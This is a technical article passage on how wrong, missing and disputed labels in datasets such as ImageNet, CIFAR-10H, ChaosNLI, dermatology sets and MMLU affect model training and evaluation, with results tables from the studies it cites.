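| Training | Original labels, 90 epochs | Original labels, 900 epochs | ReaL, 90 epochs | ReaL, 900 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 75.9% | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| Sigmoid loss | 76.3% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 82.7% |
| Doubtful images removed | 76.4% | 77.4% | 82.8% | 83.3% |
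| Both | 76.6% | 78.5% | 83.1% | 84.1% |

The changes help most in long training, where a network has more time to memorize wrong labels. But the comparison at 900 epochs overstates their benefit, because standard training did best at 270 epochs, with 76.9% on the original labels and 82.9% on ReaL. The best results with both changes were 1.6 points higher on the original labels and 1.4 points higher on ReaL.

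For the larger ResNet-152, trained for 900 epochs, the sigmoid loss alone raised ReaL accuracy by 0.4 points, and removing images alone raised it by 2.1 points. A bigger network can memorize more, which would explain why removing doubtful labels helped it more than changing the loss.

### A label for each crop

Yun and colleagues kept every image and gave each crop its own label. They started with EfficientNet-L2, a strong classifier that had also been trained on 300 million other images. Such a network averages the features it computes at a grid of positions, then turns the average into class scores. They removed the averaging and computed class scores at every position, which gave a 15-by-15 label map for each image. To save space, they stored only the five highest scores at each position.

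For each random crop used in training, the program averages the map's scores under the crop and converts them into probabilities, which become the crop's soft label. A crop of the barn can therefore have a label that is mostly "barn". Making the maps took about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 328 to train a ResNet-50.

A ResNet-50 trained this way matched 78.9% of the original validation labels, up from 77.5%. To find out why, Yun and colleagues removed one feature of the labels at a time:

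| Training labels | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Soft label for each crop | 78.9% |
| One class for each crop | 78.4% |
| One soft label for the whole image | 78.5% |
| One class for the whole image | 77.5% |
| Original label | 77.5% |

Replacing each original label with the single class that EfficientNet-L2 scored highest brought no gain. The improvement came from using labels that could include several classes and vary with the image crop.

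### Learning from one known label

In *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021), Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to name everything in an image without a stronger model's help. They took four datasets with complete labels and kept one randomly chosen correct label per training image. If the loss counted only these labels, the network could reduce it to zero by predicting that every class is present. The simplest fix is to assume the other classes are absent, which gives the sigmoid loss again. This assumption is right for most classes but wrong for every object whose label was removed.

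Their best method, ROLE, estimates the missing labels during training. It stores an adjustable probability for each class in each image. The network learns to match these estimates, and the estimates move toward the network's predictions. Both must agree with the known label, and the average number of classes per image must stay close to a set value. Cole and colleagues expected the estimates to settle on correct labels because networks fit labels that follow a visible pattern sooner than they fit arbitrary ones.

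They measured mean average precision. Average precision measures how consistently the images containing a class come first when the test images are ranked by the network's score for that class. Mean average precision is the average of this value over the classes.

| Dataset | Classes | All labels | One label, others assumed absent | One label, ROLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2012 | 20 | 89.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
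| COCO | 80 | 75.8 | 64.1 | 69.0 |
| NUS-WIDE | 81 | 52.6 | 42.0 | 51.0 |
| CUB (bird attributes) | 312 | 32.1 | 19.1 | 16.8 |

Training only the final layer at first also raised ROLE's scores. On VOC, ROLE scored within a point of training on all the labels while using a twentieth of them. It failed on CUB, where each bird has more than 30 of the listed attributes, so a single label omits nearly all of them.

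*One Positive Label is Sufficient* (2022) derives an unbiased estimate of the full-label loss from single labels. *Pseudo Labels for Single Positive Multi-Label Learning* (Arroyo, 2023) trains a second network on a first network's predictions and performs almost as well as training on full labels.

Conditions in ImageNet are less favorable than in these experiments. Cole and colleagues calculated the average number of classes per image from the complete labels and chose at random which labels to keep. ImageNet's original label instead depends on which search found the photograph, and Cole and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators also favor some objects over others.

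### An automatic multi-label training set

In *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026) produced several labels per image for the whole ImageNet training set without human annotators. Their first step finds objects without naming them. An algorithm divides each photograph into patches and compares the patches' features, which come from networks trained without labels. It splits the patches into two groups by similarity, treats one group as an object, removes it, and repeats on the rest.

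The second step trains a small classifier to name the regions. If every region got the photograph's original label, the classifier would learn to classify the background behind a guinea pig as "guinea pig". Chen and colleagues therefore kept only regions where Yun and colleagues' label maps gave the original label a probability above 75%.

Finally, the classifier labels every region, including those the filter had left out. Each class keeps the highest probability it received in any region, except the original label, which always gets 100%. Counting only probabilities of at least 50% from the classifier, 20.5% of the training images have more than one label.

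The table compares single-label training with training from scratch on the new labels. The first two columns give top-1 accuracy on the original labels and on ReaL. The last two give mean average precision after further training on the complete labels of COCO and VOC.

| Model | Original labels | ReaL | COCO | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.2 → 78.7 | 84.1 → 85.6 | 77.0 → 78.9 | 89.2 → 90.7 |
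| ResNet-101 | 79.3 → 80.2 | 84.7 → 86.7 | 79.5 → 80.2 | 90.4 → 92.2 |
| ViT-small | 81.4 → 82.0 | 87.0 → 88.1 | 79.1 → 83.3 | 91.0 → 93.3 |
| ViT-base | 83.7 → 83.4 | 88.2 → 88.8 | 83.0 → 84.7 | 92.7 → 94.5 |
| ViT-large | 84.6 → 84.3 | 88.6 → 89.3 | 84.8 → 86.4 | 93.4 → 95.0 |

The single-label vision transformers (ViTs) were models that other researchers had released, so small differences in the training code may explain part of the gains measured for ViTs. This is less of a concern for the ResNet comparisons.

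ResNet-50 improved most on images for which a single label was inadequate, with mean average precision rising by more than 3 points on images with several ReaL labels and by 0.7 points on images with one. Chen and colleagues also tested a method that, like ROLE, is meant to handle missing labels during training. It raised ReaL accuracy only from 84.1% to 84.2%, so new labels worked much better here. Training an existing ResNet-50 on the new labels for 20 more epochs brought its accuracy to 85.4%, so retraining from scratch isn't always necessary.

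To check the labels, Chen and colleagues ran the pipeline on the validation set, and a PhD student reviewed 250 images. In one group of 50, the pipeline produced all of the ReaL labels plus others, and 74% of the extra labels were correct. Most of the wrong ones were given to objects that were in the image but belong to no ImageNet class. In another group, ReaL had labels that the pipeline lacked, and 84% of those were correct. More than half of them were missing because some classes overlap, such as "laptop" and "notebook", and the pipeline gives each region only one label.

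### CIFAR-10H

For ambiguous images, developers can train on people's votes. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 votes on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, about 51 per image. Each of 2,571 people sorted 200 images into the ten classes, with occasional obvious images to catch careless work. In the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, a blurred animal might be labelled 70% "cat" and 30% "dog".

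Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on these vote shares and, for comparison, on the original labels. The loss for an image is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over its votes. Since the votes cover only the test set, they trained each network on 9,000 test images and tested it on the 50,000 training images. They also tested the networks on less familiar pictures, including a set called ImageNet-Far, in which zebras count as horses and gazelles as deer.

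| Test images | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, vote shares | Loss, single labels | Loss, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly for every network on every test set. The loss fell much more, especially on the unfamiliar images, mainly because networks trained on votes were far less confident when wrong. Peterson and colleagues also report that these networks resisted adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it, significantly better. All the networks had only 9,000 training images, and the accuracy gain might be smaller with the usual 50,000.

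Peterson and colleagues also tested whether the votes had to be specific to each image. They took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and continued training them with different kinds of labels. For DenseNet, the loss against held-out human votes was 0.59 with the original labels, 0.39 with the average votes for each class, and 0.32 with each image's own votes. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reached 0.36, achieving most of the improvement without any votes. Measured against the original labels, training on each image's own votes slightly raised the loss, from 0.14 to 0.17.

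Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10H and two language datasets. Models trained on vote shares were at least as accurate on all three, and their predictions were on average 32% closer to the annotators' votes.

### Better labels or softer labels?

Collecting votes also corrects some wrong labels, since the most popular class may differ from the original label. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of these corrections from the effect of soft labels. They collected about six judgments per image for parts of MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST, with annotators answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit. They trained small networks on the original labels, on the most popular new label, and on soft labels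 made from all the answers.

On the MNIST digits that people disagreed about, a small network called LeNet matched the most popular new label 73.9% of the time when trained on the original labels, 73.7% with corrected labels and 76.6% with soft labels. Its probabilities improved more. Its expected loss above the lowest possible value fell from 2.21 nats with the original labels to 1.66 with corrected labels and 0.67 with soft ones. Six judgments per digit were enough for this, but digits are simple images, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming the same result for photographs.

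Label smoothing is a much cheaper way to soften labels. It takes a small share ε of the probability away from the label and divides it equally among all L classes:

smoothed label = (1 − ε) × original label + ε/L for every class

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, label smoothing gives the labeled class a target of 0.91 and each other class 0.01. A clear 4 and a shape that could be a 4 or a 9 get the same target if both are labeled "4". If a network reproduces that target for a shape whose true label probabilities are 60% "4" and 40% "9", its expected loss is 1.90 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.673. On the clear 4, its loss is 0.09 nats because the target gives 9% of the probability to classes that nobody would choose.

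Smoothing can still help by discouraging extreme confidence. With one label per image, Cole and colleagues found that smoothing reached 69.2 on COCO, about the same as ROLE's 69.0. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that studies of human soft labels, including Peterson and colleagues', lack a systematic comparison with different amounts of smoothing. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the benefit of soft labels requires paying for human votes.

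The cost of collecting several labels per image matters most for large datasets. Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for 200 votes, so 50 votes for every ImageNet training image would cost about $480,000 at the same rate. The real cost would be much higher, because people can't choose quickly among 1,000 classes.

### Where do the gains appear?

The table gives each method's gain on ResNet-50, in percentage points, over single-label training in the same study. Chen and colleagues' single-label model already used label smoothing.

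| Method | Study | Original labels | ReaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Yun and colleagues | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Doubtful images removed | Yun and colleagues | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Sigmoid loss and removal, 270 epochs | Beyer and colleagues | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| Soft label for each crop | Yun and colleagues | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Automatic multi-label set | Chen and colleagues | +0.5 | +1.5 |

Removing doubtful images improved accuracy on ReaL in Beyer and colleagues' experiments, but not when Yun and colleagues used the same list of images with their own training settings. A gain on the original labels alone could mean that the network has become better at predicting ImageNet's labeling habits, because the remaining images are the ones whose labels BiT-L could predict.

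The larger vision transformers show the opposite pattern. Training on Chen and colleagues' labels lowered the accuracy of ViT-base and ViT-large by 0.3 points on the original labels but raised it by 0.6 and 0.7 points on ReaL. A developer who looked only at top-1 accuracy on the original labels would have rejected the better training labels.

ReaL isn't fully independent of these methods, because BiT-L was one of the six models used to propose its labels. COCO and VOC are better tests, because people labeled them for other purposes and with different classes. All five of Chen and colleagues' models improved on both. Yun and colleagues' ResNet-50 gained 0.5 points when retrained to locate objects in COCO. On five specialized classification tasks, it gained 3.8 points for aircraft but less than 0.4 on each of the others. It also gained 8.7 points on a test with misleading backgrounds, as one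 would hope, since it is no longer trained to label a barn as an ox.

### Do model-made labels pass on the model's errors?

Training on several labels or soft labels can give better models, but a model that produces the labels needs to be much better than the one it trains. When Yun and colleagues made label maps with a weaker labeling model, EfficientNet-B1, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 76.1%, below the 77.5% from the original labels, even though EfficientNet-B1 is more accurate than ResNet-50, at about 79%.

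A strong model's labels may repeat the original mistakes. EfficientNet-L2 had trained on ImageNet's labels for the same images it relabeled, so it could have memorized some of the wrong ones. Beyer and colleagues avoided that by holding images out. On the validation set, EfficientNet-L2 matched 18 of the 47 weasel-family labels that Kisel and colleagues' expert had rejected, so its label maps probably contain similar errors. Chen and colleagues' pipeline uses those maps and trains its own classifier on the original labels. It also always keeps the original label, so it can add a missing "suspension bridge" to a photograph labeled "pier" but can't remove "pier" if that label is wrong.

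Model-made labels can still be useful. On COCO, Yun and colleagues compared label maps made by a model with maps based on outlines people drew. ResNet-50's mean average precision rose by 3.7 points with the model's maps and 4.2 with the human ones. The larger ResNet-101 gained 2.4 and 4.3 points, so the model's imperfect labels hurt it more.

Training on labels made by networks can produce a model that agrees poorly with people when networks and people classify the images differently. Networks labeled Ambiguous-MNIST, and Pavlovic and colleagues found that people's most popular answer differed from the network-made label for about a third of the images checked. On the digits that people disagreed about, LeNet trained on the network-made labels matched 88.0% of those labels but only 56.3% of people's most popular answers. LeNet trained on people's soft labels matched 59.4% and 65.1%, respectively.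 Testing only against network-made labels would therefore have favored the first LeNet by almost 29 points, even though it agreed less with people.

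## How should a model be scored when people disagree about the answer?

Developers can use people's votes to score a model as well as to train it. Multi-label accuracy works for a photograph of several objects, because any of them is a correct answer. But when six of ten people read a digit as a 4 and four read it as a 9, at most one reading can be right. The benchmark's creators can take the majority answer, keep all the votes, ask an expert or throw the digit out. The best choice depends on why people disagree.

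### Carelessness and human label variation

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) separates plausible differences between annotators, which she calls human label variation, from errors such as slips of attention. Variation can arise because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure or several answers are correct.

Aroyo and Welty (2015) had already argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that such disagreement is informative. They asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms. Every worker chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Another sentence says that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War, so people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" on this sentence because it doesn't clearly express either relation, and a majority label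 would hide that ambiguity.

Stricter instructions can eliminate disagreement among annotators without improving the labels. One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington, D.C. in a sentence about her leaving the city.

Researchers who treat disagreement as information still need to identify careless annotators without penalizing everyone in the minority. Aroyo and Welty set aside the least clear sentences, then compare each worker's choices with those of the other workers. They count a worker as low quality only if the worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and rarely agrees with any other individual, so a group of dissenters who agree with one another would pass.

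### A hundred opinions on each item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items from three older datasets. In natural language inference, a person or model reads a context and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The researchers screened annotators with questions that had clear answers. Annotators had to answer five easy questions correctly before they could start. About one in ten later questions was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone who scored below 75% on the checks.

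| Source of items | Items | Majority label changed |
|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 1,532 | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 1,514 | 25.0% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 31.8% |

One SNLI context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators called this "definitely correct", but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither", so collecting more votes corrected a majority that had arisen by chance. In another item, a person glides under a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The original label was "definitely correct", but the new votes split 50 to 50, and collecting more would not settle the disagreement.

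The figures for SNLI and MNLI come from items on which only three of five original annotators had agreed. The changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. Nie and colleagues found that models were almost perfect on items with high agreement and barely beat guessing on items with low agreement. The low scores are weak evidence against the models, because the majority label on a 50/50 item is close to random. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) still uses these items to align language models with ambiguous labels.

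### Six votes to four

Suppose six of ten careful people read a handwritten digit as "4" and the other four read it as "9". Model A gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and model B gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the majority | Correct | Correct |
| Share of voters who gave the model's answer | 60% | 60% |
| Cross-entropy against the votes (lower is better) | 0.67 | 1.85 |
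| Votes covered by the smallest set with 90% probability | 100% | 60% |
| Abstain if the top probability is below 80% | Abstains | Answers "4" |

Majority scoring gives both models the same score because both put "4" first. It credits only the most popular answer, so a six-to-four vote counts the same as a unanimous one. A small group's majority can also differ from that of all readers by chance. If 60% of all readers would say "4" and the rest would say "9", ten random readers would produce a majority for "9" 17% of the time and a tie 20% of the time.

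If a model's score is the share of voters who agree with it, an answer of "9" earns 0.4 points instead of none. But the highest possible score on this digit is then 0.6, so a low average may reflect disagreement among voters instead of a poor model. VQA's rule of accepting any answer that three people gave would count both "4" and "9" as correct. This is fair to a model that gives the minority answer, but it makes disputed questions the easiest to get right.

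Cross-entropy separates the models because it is lowest when a model's probabilities match the votes. That minimum depends on how divided the voters are, so it must be subtracted before averages from two datasets can be compared. Here, Model B is 1.18 nats above the minimum. Cross-entropy is also sensitive to careless votes. If one person in ten picks "7" by mistake on a clear 4, and a model gave "7" a probability of one in a million, that mistake adds 1.38 nats to the model's score on the image.

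A model can also return a set of answers. If it lists its most probable classes until their total reaches 90%, model A returns both digits and model B returns only "4". Counting how many votes each set covers favors model A because its set includes both digits. This score would also favor a model that always listed all ten digits, so it must be reported with the average set size. Conformal prediction, a common way to build such sets, uses held-out labeled examples to choose a cutoff at which the sets contain the label at a chosen rate. If those are majority labels, a set containing only "4" counts as fully correct in this example. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) instead calibrates the sets to probabilities derived from all the experts' annotations.

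A model that abstains passes uncertain cases to a person. This helps if the person can learn more, for example by looking at the whole census form, but not if they can only add another vote on the same image. A model can raise its accuracy on the cases it answers by declining the difficult ones, so the share of cases it answers matters as much as the accuracy.

### Why calibration to a majority fails

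*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that calibration tests mislead when "right" means matching the majority. Suppose annotators split six to four on each of 100 digits. A model that gives each majority answer a probability of 0.6 reports the split exactly, but its accuracy is 100% and its confidence is 60%. By the usual measure, it is badly underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.40. A model that gives each majority answer 0.99 has an error of only 0.01.

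The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Baan and colleagues calculated it on ChaosNLI's SNLI items for RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on SNLI, and for an "oracle" that reports the exact share of an item's 100 votes that each label received. They also tried temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidence of all predictions with a single setting.

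| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Average distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa with temperature scaling | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst calibration error of the three, although no prediction could describe the voters' uncertainty better. The last column shows the measure that Baan and colleagues propose instead, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. For the digit whose votes split six to four, it is 0 for model A and 0.39 for model B. By this measure, temperature scaling helped only a little. It reduced the number of very bad predictions but also the number of nearly perfect ones.

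The distance works only with many votes per item. If each item had one vote, drawn from a 60/40 split, model A's expected distance would be 0.48 and model B's 0.40, so the overconfident model would score better. Cross-entropy is safer for a benchmark with few votes per item, because its expected value is the same with one vote as with a hundred.

### Carrying dermatologists' disagreement into an accuracy figure

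In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied models that diagnose skin problems from three photographs taken with consumer cameras. The models choose among 419 conditions. For each case, several dermatologists ranked the conditions they thought possible, with ties allowed.

In one case, six dermatologists each ranked the conditions they thought possible. Four listed hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and five listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The usual way to combine such rankings gives each dermatologist's top choice a weight of 1, the next 1/2 and the third 1/3, with tied conditions sharing their weight. Across the six rankings, hemangioma gets 33% of the total weight and melanoma gets 27%, so standard scoring treats hemangioma as the only right answer.

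Stutz and colleagues treat the weights as uncertain. For each case they draw 1,000 sets of probabilities scattered around the dermatologists' weights. A reliability setting controls the scatter, so that more trust in the dermatologists keeps the draws closer together. The most probable condition in each draw serves as the right answer for that draw. If yᵢₘ is that condition for case i and draw m, and Cᵢ contains the model's three best guesses, then

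adjusted top-3 accuracy = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σₘ [yᵢₘ ∈ Cᵢ]

where N is the number of cases, M is the number of draws, and the bracket equals 1 if the guesses include the condition and 0 if they don't.

In the example, one model predicted hemangioma and two kinds of mole, while another predicted hemangioma, one kind of mole and melanoma. Standard top-3 scoring would count both as correct. The adjusted score is 52% for the model that left out melanoma and 99% for the other. Stutz and colleagues also tried a different statistical model, which assumes that each dermatologist picks conditions one after another, with the chance of picking each condition proportional to its plausibility. With that method, the scores were 70% and 100%, in the same order.

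The top condition often changed from draw to draw in at least a quarter of the cases. At a medium reliability setting, accuracy on the whole test set differed by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws. Adjusted accuracy fell when the dermatologists were assumed to be less reliable, and the standard scores were usually too high. People disagree much less about photographs of everyday objects. By the same method, the top label was less than 99% certain for only 178 of the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10H.

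The 4-point range does not measure how accuracy would vary with new patients, because it leaves out chance in which cases entered the test set. It also depends on a reliability setting that nobody has measured, so Stutz and colleagues report results for many settings. Finally, the range considers only the top condition. If the dermatologists are trusted completely, hemangioma ranks first in every draw and melanoma's 27% has no effect on the score. Stutz and colleagues therefore also required a model's top two or three guesses to be the same conditions as the dermatologists'. Scores dropped sharply, and the order of the four classifiers they tested changed.

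Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the least certain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive pictures, and little of it to mistakes. The review was informal, but *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* reports results consistent with it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among dermatologists was 0.28 on images that both they and neural networks tended to get wrong, compared with 0.46 on ordinary images.

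### Whose judgment should count?

The label that most experts choose can still be wrong. *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* compared dermatologists' votes with biopsies for 402 melanomas and 402 harmless moles. About 21 dermatologists judged each photograph. The majority missed 141 melanomas and called 136 moles melanoma, so it was wrong on about a third of the images.

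A model that reproduced those votes perfectly would miss 35% of the melanomas, but testing it against the votes would not reveal this. A network trained and tested on the votes scored 75.0%, close to the 73.8% scored by one trained and tested on the biopsy results.

Medical diagnosis provides the best argument for a single authoritative answer, because whether a mole is cancerous doesn't depend on what people think of its photograph. Researchers at Google Research hold that claims about a medical model's accuracy require a reference standard, meaning the best available method of establishing whether the patient has the condition. Without one, developers should report only how well the model agrees with some other method. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) argues that agreement with expert annotators is the best anyone can hope for, because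 the true label probabilities are unknown. That seems right when the photograph is the only evidence, but too pessimistic when someone can do a biopsy.

Adjudication, in which experts discuss a case until they agree on an answer, is a weaker remedy. It can correct a mistake or reveal a detail that one expert overlooked. But as Stutz and colleagues note, it can't add information that the picture lacks, so a panel's unanimous answer may hide a six-to-four split in opinion.

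Experts may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. Aroyo and Welty give the example of a sentence in which a physician identifies "the relationship" between hemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked the sentence as expressing "causes" because they knew that hemophilia causes the disease. Crowd workers read it literally and marked no relation, which is the better label for teaching a program what sentences express. The experts also agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences. Ordinary readers may therefore be the right judges of what a sentence implies, even though herpetologists are the right judges of a snake's species.

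When the question is which answer people prefer, the only facts are their preferences. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for errors in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 label errors in the test set. When two other language models judged the same pairs, at least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. The paper attributes the gap mainly to differences in how strict the models are. Some of the 191 labels may reflect genuine preferences that differ from the models' judgments.

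### Plain mistakes in answer keys

Other errors are much easier to settle. MMLU, a widely used test of language models, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions per subject, tracing them to their original sources where possible. They estimate that 6.5% of all MMLU questions are faulty. In virology the figure was 57%, mostly because the answer key was wrong. For example, the answer marked correct in one question is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

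When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty virology questions, the language model Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first among ten models. They report a rise from 16th to first, but the 16th place comes from a longer list of models. Only 43 questions remained, and the best of the ten models answered three more correctly than the worst.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks. They inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, corrected wrong answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. One problem was to find how many bags of cookies someone has, given that they have 14 bags, and the answer in the key was 2.

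| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Keys corrected | Average errors per model, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 → 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 → 5.2 |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 56.2 → 9.9 |
| Winograd WSC (pronouns) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 → 15.0 |

Faults in the benchmark caused about half the apparent errors on GSM8K. The rest were real model errors that developers had been dismissing as label noise. The cleaned questions also exposed a strange pattern of errors in three models of the time. When the researchers asked which of two events happened second, these models named the first more than 85% of the time.

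Vendrow and colleagues checked 100 of the same mathematics questions as Gema and colleagues, and the two teams disagreed on only one. This suggests that careful people can agree on the errors in a mathematics answer key, whereas ChaosNLI's annotators were still divided after a hundred votes.

Work from 2026 finds the same kind of faults in newer tests. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that errors in the answer key limit scores on ArabicMMLU, an Arabic counterpart of MMLU, to about 96%. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 medical questions, and 125 of its objections stood after review. Removing those questions raised all twelve models' accuracies by two to three percentage points and changed their ranking only by separating two tied models. Some increase was inevitable, because at least nine in ten of the audited questions had been answered wrongly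 by at least one model.

Correcting an answer key is a stronger test than removing questions, because a correction can also lower a score. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested systems on choosing the meaning of a word in a sentence. Correcting 211 labels changed 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. A model that had memorized the old labels should have lost many more. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used models' patterns of right and wrong answers to find faulty labels. By contrast with GPT-5.5, one reward model, a model that grades other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the labels identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models, so it may have learned the mistakes, like EVA-02 on ImageNet.

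Errors in an answer key also distort measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so a model that correctly answered eight was marked wrong. If the model was confident in that answer, it was scored as overconfident. Correcting such errors raised measured accuracy by three to four points and made the models look much better calibrated.

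### What filtering out disputed items hides

Vendrow and colleagues wanted to learn whether models are reliable on clear questions, and removing unclear ones makes sense for that aim. But they had to remove 352 of 600 questions about photographs from VQA v2. One asked whether a baby had socks on when there was no way to tell. A model that confidently answers "yes" makes a mistake that the benchmark can't measure once the question is removed.

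Medical tests can lose even more of their cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 716 cases, each reviewed by three dermatologists. In only 318 did all three consider the photographs good enough to judge. Patients will keep sending photographs like those in the other 398, so a score on the 318 is little guide to how a model would handle them. Problems with the format of the published labels then cut the set to 78 cases. These were harder than the 240 that dropped out, because they had more possible diagnoses and the dermatologists were less confident about them, so filtering doesn't always make a test easier.

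Keeping disputed items and scoring them against the majority also has a drawback. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the right answer is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If voters split 60/40 between two labels, an expert who is as divided as the voters would match the majority 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and if they split 50/50, the expert and the coin toss would score the same.

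Reporting accuracy separately for items with high and low agreement, along with the number of each, avoids both problems. This requires the individual votes, which most benchmarks don't publish. Plank urges creators to release them, even if only for a small part of the data.
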